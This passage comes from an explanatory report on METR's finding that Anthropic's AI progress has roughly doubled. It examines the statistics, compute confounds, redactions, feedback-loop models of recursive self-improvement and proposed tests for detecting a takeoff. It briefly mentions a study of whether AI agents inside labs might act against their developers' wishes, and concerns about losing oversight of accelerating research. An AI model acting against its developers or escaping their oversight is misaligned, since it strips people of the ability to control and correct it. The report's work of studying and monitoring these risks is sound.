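| Are the models improving faster? | Scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks and graded answers | Whether the gains extend to work that is hard to grade |
| Did training compute cause it? | Training compute in many areas of the company's work | Little, if the records are complete |
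| Did AI cause it? | Staff surveys by team, code counts, spending on agents, records of research that AI did on its own, staff numbers | What would have happened without AI |
| Will something hold progress back? | Past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, data and chips, and forecasts for a future model | Whether past trends will continue |

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misreadings, but it also means the company under review took part in the analysis.

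METR took no payment. It gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. In return, METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR could also publish its main conclusions about risk freely, even if Anthropic had removed some of the reasons for them.

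### How the figure of 1.9 arises

The measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. Each model has a score and a date. A line through the scores from before October 2025 gives the old pace in points per year, and a line through the later scores gives the new one. The speed-up is the new pace divided by the old. Thomas explains the method in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* with the example of an index that used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, which means its pace has doubled.

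The real numbers seem close to that. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend in METR's chart as 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 puts the old pace at about 15 points a year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic "appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before.

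METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. With an old pace of 15 points a year, the new pace would be between about 23 and 42. Even the low end is well above 15, so chance scatter in the scores is unlikely to explain the whole change. But this kind of interval doesn't account for a badly chosen index or baseline. Thomas notes that the estimate varied more widely when METR tried other methods. Overall, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, which is also a wider range than the interval.

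If an analyst sets the date of the break where the line already looks steeper, the method will tend to exaggerate the change, and the usual interval won't correct for it.

### A steeper line or a single jump

A one-time jump can look much like a faster pace. In the invented example below, an index has been rising by 15 points a year and stands at 130. In one case the pace doubles, and in the other it stays the same but an unusually large model adds 10 points once, after six months.

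| Months later | Pace doubles | One jump of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 137.5 | 133.75 |
| 6 | 145 | 147.5 |
| 9 | 152.5 | 151.25 |
| 12 | 160 | 155 |
| Slope of the best-fitting line | 30 a year | 27 a year |

The jump alone produces a measured speed-up of 1.8 (27 ÷ 15), although research is going no faster than before. Readers can distinguish the jump from faster research only by looking at later models, because their scores go back to rising by 3.75 points every three months.

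The three unreleased models, which The Indian Express lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, matter because they gave METR several more months of scores after the jump at Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. With those scores included, the old pace no longer fitted.

dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a jump on its own, but finds that a jump combined with a smaller change of pace fits quite well. In that version the line after Mythos is 1.63 times as steep as the line before it. For anyone asking how fast research is going now, 1.63 would then be the better figure, since the jump won't repeat itself every year. This is one forum user's analysis, with charts that Claude Opus 5.5 drew, and there are many ways to draw lines through so few points. But it shows that a reader can accept every score in METR's chart and still doubt the 1.9.

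The new models may also add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models, and the scores in each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress. dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of the same underlying model. If so, Model 2 and the early Model 3 are partly repeat measurements, and the case for a faster pace depends more on Model 4.

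### Why METR ruled out training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute, but its use was already growing each year during the baseline period. Steady growth produces a steady slope, so compute could explain a steeper one only if it had started growing faster.

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute triples. If algorithms had kept improving at their old pace, doubling progress would have taken a 27-fold increase in compute instead. An increase that large, or even a third as large, would be very hard to miss in the company's records.

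Readers can't see these records, but this is the easiest of METR's judgments to accept because it mostly requires comparing one recorded quantity with another.

### What the 80% means

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of today's acceleration is much less certain, as METR stresses. It requires guessing how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, the increase equals the old pace, and AI supplies 80% of it. Without AI, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. AI therefore multiplies its progress by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), which matches the AI Futures Project's figure. The next table repeats the calculation for METR's range of speed-ups and for a share below 80%.

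| Total speed-up | AI's factor if its share is 80% | AI's factor if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Someone could thus agree with METR that progress has doubled and still think that AI has made it only a third faster.

METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and it didn't claim that AI started it. The podcast host Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. A breakthrough raises scores once, whereas a steeper trend needs larger improvements month after month. This argument is persuasive, but a fruitful new method can keep producing gains for a long time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives reinforcement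 learning as an example of progress having become easier. If Anthropic is still benefiting from such a method, progress could slow when the gains run out, however much AI its researchers use.

Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The public remainder is largely the staff's own reports, which METR called hard to interpret, and an argument that rules out other causes. That argument works only if the analyst has thought of all the causes that matter.

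### Research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes another cause, Anthropic's use of more chips to test ideas. If AI made the researchers more productive, they would have more ideas to test, and the company would have a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

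Tadepalli uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour. When labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the growth. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. He says his main result doesn't depend on this formula.

Extra chips would also make METR's result easier to reconcile with modest estimates of uplift. On these weights, doubling progress takes an uplift of about 7.4 if research compute stays on its old path. If Anthropic gave its researchers twice as many chips as they would otherwise have had, an uplift of about 4.2 would be enough. With three times as many chips, the required uplift would be 3, which isn't far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5.

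But Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentive to buy them. Supporting the objection would require figures on how quickly research compute grew before and after October 2025, which only the company could provide.

Credit for the speed-up is also hard to divide between AI and chips. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, then without AI it would have had neither those chips nor the faster researchers. Compared with that scenario, AI caused nearly all of the speed-up. AI's share is much smaller if we measure how much faster research would have gone with AI but with chips on their earlier trend. Both answers could be correct. Someone predicting what Anthropic will do next should use the comparison without AI, while a lawmaker who could limit research compute should care more about the effect of the chips. Tadepalli concludes that his result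 favours regulations that restrict chips.

### No bottleneck in sight

METR looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would. It wasn't confident about this. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it warned that it might be missing important ones.

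METR changed its mind several times in eleven weeks and might well have done so again in a twelfth. The absence of a visible bottleneck is better evidence about the next few months than about the end of the year, because a bottleneck often appears only once everything else has sped up. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR examined each one.

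The past year offers some indirect evidence. Davidson argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled progress without labs running short of compute, and that this rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks he has seen economists endorse. He thinks compute could still become a limit somewhat later. If Tadepalli is right, even this modest inference is too strong, because a lab that bought more research chips as its researchers sped up hasn't shown that it could have managed without the extra chips.

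### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

A day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. She compared METR's estimate with the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained before AI contributed much. The policy sets the threshold at twice that pace.

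The policy also compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. If METR's central figures are right, that expected pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so doubling it would take a speed-up of 2.4 over the old pace. A speed-up of 2 falls short on this stricter reading. The outcome therefore depends on the 80% figure, which METR can explain least in public.

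When Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, it relied partly on what it expected from future models, so its decision doesn't show whether October's pace was enough. In its companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, even if they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### METR's own reasons for doubt

METR listed several ways in which it might have misjudged the acceleration. Its estimate could be too low if it gave too little weight to:

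- signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months
- the chance that automating more research tasks will speed progress up again
- evidence that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effect on the real world

It could be too high if METR gave too little weight to:

- causes of research progress other than AI
- the AECI's focus on tasks whose results are easy to check
- reasons why Anthropic's early progress, from 2023 to 2025, was unusually slow

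If Anthropic's normal pace was really 18 points a year and something had held it down to 15 during the baseline period, the speed-up would be 1.6 (29 ÷ 18), not 1.9. On Epoch AI's index, the best public models from all companies have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Anthropic's old pace may have been ordinary for the industry rather than unusually slow. But points on the two indices may not be the same size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

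The focus on easily checked tasks is a more serious problem. The AECI consists mostly of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", a limit that most headlines left out. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at these tasks but hardly faster at choosing which experiments to run. METR said it was even less certain how far the acceleration carried over to broader and vaguer work.

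The doubts don't simply cancel out. One of the reasons for a higher figure, further automation, is more about where the pace is going than what it was in October, while the slow baseline and the easy tasks both directly affect the measurement. A single figure for October's speed-up on research as a whole should probably be a little below 2, though METR had seen evidence that the public hasn't.

### What the redactions hide

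In his commentary of 10 November, Markus Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. METR largely concedes this, writing that the report doesn't make the evidence transparent and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal for such an important question.

METR worked within the rules and published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. thezvi infers that the published argument from AECI scores is only the part Anthropic let METR show, and that METR has a stronger case it couldn't share. That may be true, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it could have persuaded METR's staff without persuading everyone who saw it. Some of METR's own team disagreed about what it showed, and the doubling is the view of most, but not all, of the people who worked on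 the project.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied for the company on the day of publication. He is also its responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV, so he has a role in deciding whether Anthropic has reached its own thresholds. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that giving other developers a "roadmap" would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

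Others could check the evidence without it being published, which weakens his argument. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full report in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. thezvi repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let legislators see the evidence without necessarily showing it to competitors.

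The talk of a roadmap is only slight evidence that Anthropic has found something worth copying, because a company protecting ordinary trade secrets would give the same reason.

### How far METR depended on Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR, chose what to withhold and supplied nearly all the data. METR could not compel Anthropic to share anything. It also relies on the company's goodwill for free use of its models and for future work of this kind.

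McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and what METR published supports him. It included two criticisms that an evaluator trying mainly to please its host would have left out. In May, METR wrote that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Later, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR wrote that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

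It is harder to rule out that Anthropic influenced the result through the data it supplied. Inventing test scores, code counts and spending records that agreed with each other would take a lot of work, and many employees would know about it. Leaving out an awkward data set would be much easier. METR knew which of its requests Anthropic had turned down, but it couldn't request records it didn't know existed.

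McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This adds little confirmation, because he and METR were looking at the same data. He stressed the assessment's less-noticed conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Like METR, he thought the pace could increase further by default.

Some of these weaknesses may be smaller next time. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, broadly like that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.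 This arrangement is separate from the November assessment. Evaluators with such access could find records themselves instead of asking for them. But some evidence about acceleration might still count as architecture details, so the next verdict could also be missing important parts.

### Anthropic's own analysis

McCandlish promised Anthropic's own report on the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", and said it would also set out new safety and security measures.

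A second report from the same data can't confirm METR's result as a separate study at another lab could. If Anthropic also finds a speed-up of about 2, that will mainly show that its staff and METR read the records alike. Anthropic would help more by releasing evidence that it made METR remove. Figures for the growth of research compute before and after October 2025 would test Tadepalli's objection. Dated scores on tasks that people have to grade would show whether the faster pace extends beyond easily checked work. Anthropic's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, published with its method, would give outsiders something to compare with METR's 80%.

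## Decide what would show a takeoff

In a takeoff, progress would have to keep speeding up, so a single doubling of its pace isn't enough to show one. Epoch AI found that the top score among public models on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI did little of the labs' own work then, and no takeoff followed. The index has since climbed by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year.

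But a gradual takeoff would also begin with a modest speed-up. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes an early model of this by researcher Tom Davidson. In the model, AI first speeds research up a little and later does most of it. AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Early on, such a takeoff would be hard to distinguish from a one-time speed-up due to a useful tool.

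Waiting until AI can do all the research isn't a safe way to detect a takeoff, because research could speed up substantially before then. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### The feedback condition

Economists have a simple model of how ideas build on each other, which Charles Jones published in 1995 and Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let A be the efficiency of a lab's algorithms. If A doubles, the lab needs half as much training compute to reach the same level of ability. Let E be research effort. Then:

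growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. For most of AI's history, labs kept A growing by adding people and chips fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the lab stops buying chips. Each time the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, so E grows in proportion to A. Measuring E in units that make the two equal gives:

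growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The returns parameter r is λ ÷ β, which is roughly the number of times algorithms double in efficiency each time research effort doubles. With compute fixed, each improvement makes the next one come faster only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took six months and λ were 1.

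| Doubling | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.9 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Third | 4.0 months | 6 months | 10.9 months |
| Fourth | 3.3 months | 6 months | 14.6 months |
| Fifth | 2.7 months | 6 months | 19.7 months |

People have left the research entirely in all three columns, but only the column for 1.4 shows a takeoff.

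Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally by asking how much the flow of new improvements rises when A rises by 1%, counting every route by which A affects it. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder, and better algorithms produce better AI researchers. If the flow rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates. If it rises by less, progress fizzles out unless something else is added. In industries from farming to semiconductors, where the technology doesn't do research, the figure is well below 1%, so they need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

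They also point out that the loop's strength can change. Progress could accelerate for a year or two and then run into a limit, and even that temporary acceleration would matter a great deal.

### How a shortage of chips changes r

Suppose r is 1.4 when research labour and compute grow together. If compute stays fixed, doubling the labour gives only √2 times the research effort under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, so r halves to 0.7. The lab moves from the accelerating column of the table to the slowing one, even though the difficulty of finding ideas hasn't changed.

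With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, r would be 0.77. The loop would accelerate on its own only if labour's weight were above 0.71 (1 ÷ 1.4).

If labour is a poor substitute for chips, chips limit research more as AI labour grows. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, an extra 1% of labour at first adds 0.5% to research effort. Once labour has grown 12-fold, another 1% adds only about 0.08%, and an r of 1.4 has shrunk to 0.11. An early speed-up in research is therefore weak evidence that it will continue.

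This calculation may be too cautious in assuming that an algorithm twice as efficient provides only twice as much labour of the same quality. Better models may also do better research. If useful labour quadrupled each time efficiency doubled, that would offset the halving and return r to 1.4.

### Davidson's three links

On 12 November, Davidson explained how METR's report had changed his view of each link in the loop. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. A weakness in any of these links weakens the whole loop.

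He changed his mind most about the link from better models to more research labour. He now thinks it is much stronger, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index brought a large increase in research labour, after adjusting for quality.

**From more labour to more research effort.** He changed his view only a little here, since he had always thought a later compute limit more plausible than an immediate one. He also mentions that some algorithms may be useful only in very large training runs. If much progress depends on such algorithms, it would slow without growth in training compute, however many ideas the AI researchers had.

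He thinks the link from more effort to better models is also a little stronger than he had believed, because reinforcement learning had made progress easier.

Davidson argues that anyone who accepts the faster pace has to think at least one link is stronger than they thought. Someone who doubts that AI supplied the labour should conclude that the same research effort produces more progress. That doesn't quite follow, because research effort may have grown for a reason outside the loop. If Anthropic bought many more chips for experiments, progress could have doubled while all three links stayed as weak as before.

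The report moved him strongly towards expecting fully automated research soon, and moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. He thinks it "could go either way". Even without a takeoff, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he believes people couldn't handle.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra went further the day after METR's report came out, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She bases this on an estimate of how much AI must already be helping.

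She assumes algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast as before. She also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so labour has to grow by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of the speedup. Faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, and Anthropic can hire people only at about its old rate, so AI's help must keep growing to hold progress at the new pace. She guesses that after several months the uplift needs to be about 10. She calls this figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12 that staff reported.

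Because research needs ever more help to keep up its pace, a doubled pace that lasts for years would show that some input keeps growing faster than it used to, even if the pace never rises again. That input could be AI labour or research compute.

To get from there to superintelligence within a year, the uplift has to keep rising fast enough for progress to accelerate. In Rodriguez's example, if two years of progress at the old pace now take one year, the next two years' worth could take six months, the two after that three months, and the two after that six weeks. Starting from October 2026, all the later steps together would take less than a year, no matter how many there were.

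The result depends almost entirely on how much shorter each step is than the one before:

| Each step takes | Time to make six more years of old-pace progress |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 10.5 months |
| 80% as long as the last | About 23 months |
| As long as the last | 36 months |

Nobody has measured this ratio. METR found one change of pace, and we would need at least one more to estimate how fast the pace is rising. Mowshowitz similarly notes that in forecasts for 2027, small differences in acceleration lead to dramatic differences in dates.

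Cotra's assumptions also make compounding harder. If doubling the speed of algorithmic research takes four times the labour, and ideas keep getting harder to find, each new model has to make researchers much more productive than the last one did. A model that makes them 12 times as productive instead of 10 wouldn't be enough to start another doubling.

### How strong the loop is now

In September, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reported uplift, they estimated that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents came out. They therefore judged that the feedback loops between AI progress and AI research were strengthening but "not currently strong enough".

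The difference between a 9% and a 15% return per point grows because the returns compound. At 14 points a year, a 9% return multiplies research productivity by 3.3 in a year, and a 15% return multiplies it by 7.1.

Anthropic's later staff polls can serve as a rough check. Reported productivity rose sixfold in the eleven months to October 2026, from 2 to 12 times the level without AI. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, the company's models gained about 27 points on its own index over that time. A sixfold rise over 27 points is about 7% per point, which is below the 15% threshold, so even these extravagant-looking polls don't imply a self-sustaining loop by this test. The comparison assumes that a point means the same on both indices and that staff exaggerated by the same factor throughout. The 15% threshold is also very uncertain.

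Naam is more sceptical still and estimates that the loop would have to be several times stronger to sustain itself.

Much of the disagreement is about compute. Some economists think that if labour suddenly grows faster but compute doesn't, progress will barely speed up. Davidson thinks Anthropic's doubling rules this out, because he believes only labour had accelerated. But METR was confident only that *training* compute hadn't grown faster than before. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball points out that AI agents run on inference compute, the chips that run finished models, which every leading lab has expanded enormously since METR's baseline period. He also reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, complained of a lack of rigour or pointed to Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on compute.

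This objection matters for the feedback condition, which assumes a fixed number of chips. If a lab runs twice as many agents by buying twice as many chips, the extra labour doesn't count as feedback. Only extra labour that comes from more efficient or more capable models does.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI said this coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and with more available compute, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The company expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

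### What each explanation predicts

More data may not end the argument. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that people disagree partly because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can reconcile the same new data with opposite views. It helps if they write down beforehand what they expect to see.

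The table does this for a takeoff and three other explanations of a faster pace. A "strong tool" is AI that makes researchers much more productive but doesn't improve itself fast enough to keep the pace rising. "Faster spending" means labs are buying research compute more quickly than before. More than one explanation can be true at once, so the predictions describe what each would add.

| Observation | Takeoff | Strong tool with a one-time gain | Faster spending | Benchmark-specific gains |
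|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency at fixed compute | Each doubling comes sooner than the last, although research compute grows no faster | Doublings speed up once, then hold steady or slow down | Doublings speed up only while research compute grows faster | Large gains on tests that labs train for, small gains elsewhere |
| Index slopes across labs | Slopes keep getting steeper, starting at the labs with the best internal AI | One bend at each lab as it adopts the tools | Slopes follow each lab's growth in compute | Different indices disagree about the slope |
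| Work done without human help | Spreads to choosing goals and experiments, and the pace rises with it | Levels off at tasks that people have specified well | Grows mainly with the budget for running agents | High where a computer scores the work, low where people do |
| Results on messy tasks | Improve faster and faster, perhaps after a delay | Improve faster once | Improve faster while spending grows faster | Hardly improve |
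| Returns to added staff | Shrink, because AI supplies most of the labour | Grow, because every new person gets the tool | Depend on how many chips the new staff get | Show up mostly in test scores |

**Algorithmic efficiency** is the most direct test. Cunningham and colleagues mention one simple measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. A lab could do something similar for its current models by training a mid-sized model with its methods from several dates, on the same chips for the same time. Methods from three dates would give two rates of improvement, enough to see whether the rate rose. The lab would also have to report how fast its research compute grew, since faster growth in compute could also raise the rate. Very small models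 aren't ideal for this test because some methods only help at large scale.

**The slopes differ between labs.** The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is a speed-up of 1.17 over Epoch AI's figure of 14 since late 2024. METR found a speed-up of 1.9 at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers each ran 5.7 agent-workdays a day in October, up from 0.5 in May, which is some evidence that running far more agents doesn't by itself double the pace. But most of the growth in agent use is so recent that its effects may not have reached finished models, and an average since August 2025 would hide a change in the last few months.

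Anthropic's own slope is also disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on the redacted evidence rather than these scores.

The choice of models can also create or hide a bend in the trend. Epoch AI therefore tests for acceleration on four versions of its data. One includes only models that set a record, and another includes only the main numbered releases of three big labs.

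*METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of labs' compute and can't expand as quickly. If growth slows while labs use ever more AI in research, that would favour a one-time gain over a takeoff. If it speeds up again after reinforcement learning has reached that share, that would count against a one-time gain.

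**Who had the ideas** is a better sign of autonomous work than who wrote the code. When OpenAI asked its researchers about GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

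That is a small step in the direction a takeoff predicts, in one part of one lab, and people may give the machine too much or too little credit. There may never be a clear moment when AI takes over AI research. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, said that a recent five-level scale of self-improvement describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there might be no obvious last model that people built. A regular count of where ideas came from would be more useful than an announcement that AI had become independent.

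**Messy tasks** can help show whether AI's gains are specific to benchmarks. In March, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed an automatic test, according to METR's *Notes*. If that share stayed at a half while test scores soared, the scores would be overstating the gain. Scores can also understate progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that improvement on mathematics tests hasn't sped up much even as AI solves famous open problems. A flat index therefore doesn't rule out a takeoff on its own. METR's Cunningham and Rush have also looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records avoid the artificial tasks of benchmarks, but a burst of discoveries could also come from more people searching.

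**Returns to added staff** have received the least public attention. If a team of 20 hires 10 more people and speeds up at least as much as it would have in 2024, human labour is still scarce and valuable. If it hardly speeds up, AI may be supplying the labour, or a shortage of chips may be limiting progress. Comparing teams with different amounts of compute would help show which. METR saw Anthropic's headcounts and its records attributing progress to particular staff, so at least one lab already keeps some of the data.

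### Who could make the observations

Labs still have their old code and records, so they could run the most informative tests now, while outsiders would mostly have to wait.

| Observation | Who could make it | How soon | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency at fixed compute | The lab, with an outside evaluator checking | Weeks for past methods, 6 to 12 months for a new trend | Old and new training methods, spare chips, records of research compute |
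| Index slopes across labs | Anyone for public models, labs or evaluators for internal ones | First half of 2027 for public models, several months sooner for internal ones | None for public models, scores and completion dates for the rest |
| Work done without human help | The lab or outside raters | Weeks for one sample, then every quarter | Agent logs, work records and interviews |
| Results on messy tasks | Independent evaluators with human graders | A few months | Several generations of models and a fixed set of unpublished tasks |
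| Returns to added staff | The lab, or economists working with it | About a year, because new staff take time to settle in | Headcount, compute and progress for each team |

The waiting times are rough estimates. They also assume that a lab doesn't simply refuse, as it currently can.

In October 2026, METR published a list of questions that it thinks the public needs to understand to judge the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Its assessment of Anthropic, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German, then described how the company's data had changed METR's answers. The question most relevant to a takeoff is what might hold progress back. METR concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration because it had seen neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns. A measured rise in algorithmic efficiency at fixed compute would be much stronger evidence than not having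 seen such limits.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that labs could report regularly, including capital's share of research spending. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing people, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive or that the lab is training bigger models. They also raise two questions that matter even if r is below 1: whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee the research as it accelerates.

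For a forecasting study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of "effective compute", which combines training compute with the efficiency of algorithms. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold, so three years of progress in one would be a 729-fold increase (9 × 9 × 9). If training compute only tripled, algorithms would have to become 243 times as efficient. A numerical threshold makes it harder to argue afterwards about whether a lab crossed it.

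OpenAI thinks the law should require labs to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement. It divides its own figures into what goes into research, how researchers work, and what the research produces. So far it has published much more about agent use and task success than about what the research produces. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* rightly notes that increases in research activity don't establish faster scientific progress. A law that required labs to report only agent hours and lines of code wouldn't show whether a takeoff was happening.

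Evaluators who work inside a lab could notice a change of pace before the models come out. The six METR employees with staff-like access at Anthropic, for example, could follow the same measures from month to month. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that these evaluators are far less independent than the bank examiners Anthropic compares them to. Companies still decide which evaluators get access. One lab's data also can't show whether progress is speeding up across the industry.

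An earlier project suggests that several labs can take part at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all cooperated on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may guard data on research speed more closely, since rivals could learn from it what works.

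Compulsory audits are still being developed through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Ball, who opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, would require the largest companies to embed outside evaluators and undergo audits of whether they follow their own safety practices. The think tank IFP also supports some preparation. It finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but thinks people understand much less about how much this will speed up AI progress.

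A lab could pass an audit of its safety practices without the auditors learning whether AI progress was speeding up. To detect a takeoff, they would also need the growth of research compute and the results of the efficiency test, at least every few months. Labs could share these in confidence.

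## Combine the evidence into a judgment

Conclusive data on a takeoff could take years to arrive, but lawmakers, investors and people choosing a career have to act before then. They can form a judgment from the statements and reports they already have by asking the same question about each. The probabilities below illustrate the method and are not estimates of what is happening at any lab.

### The likelihood ratio

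The strength of a statement as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make it if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the speaker was equally likely to make the statement either way, so it is not evidence for or against the claim.

Suppose a listener is judging the claim "AI has doubled the pace at this lab", which counts as true here if the lab's models are improving about twice as fast as in a stated baseline period and AI accounts for most of the increase. The listener initially gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, which would be reasonable for someone who knew that careful outsiders expected a much smaller speed-up. Then the lab's chief executive asserts it. The listener thinks a chief executive would do so 90% of the time if the claim were true and 45%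 of the time if it were false, since the executive might honestly misread one good model or want to impress investors.

If 1,000 labs were in this position, AI would have doubled the pace at 200 of them, and 180 of those labs' chief executives would say so. At the other 800, 360 chief executives would make the same claim falsely. The claim would therefore be true at 180 of the 540 labs where the chief executive makes it, or 33%.

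Suppose an outside auditor then examines all 540 labs and reports a doubling at 75% of those where the claim is true and 15% of those where it is false, a ratio of 5. The auditor would report a doubling at 135 labs where the claim is true and 54 where it is false, so a listener who hears such a report should give the claim a 71% probability.

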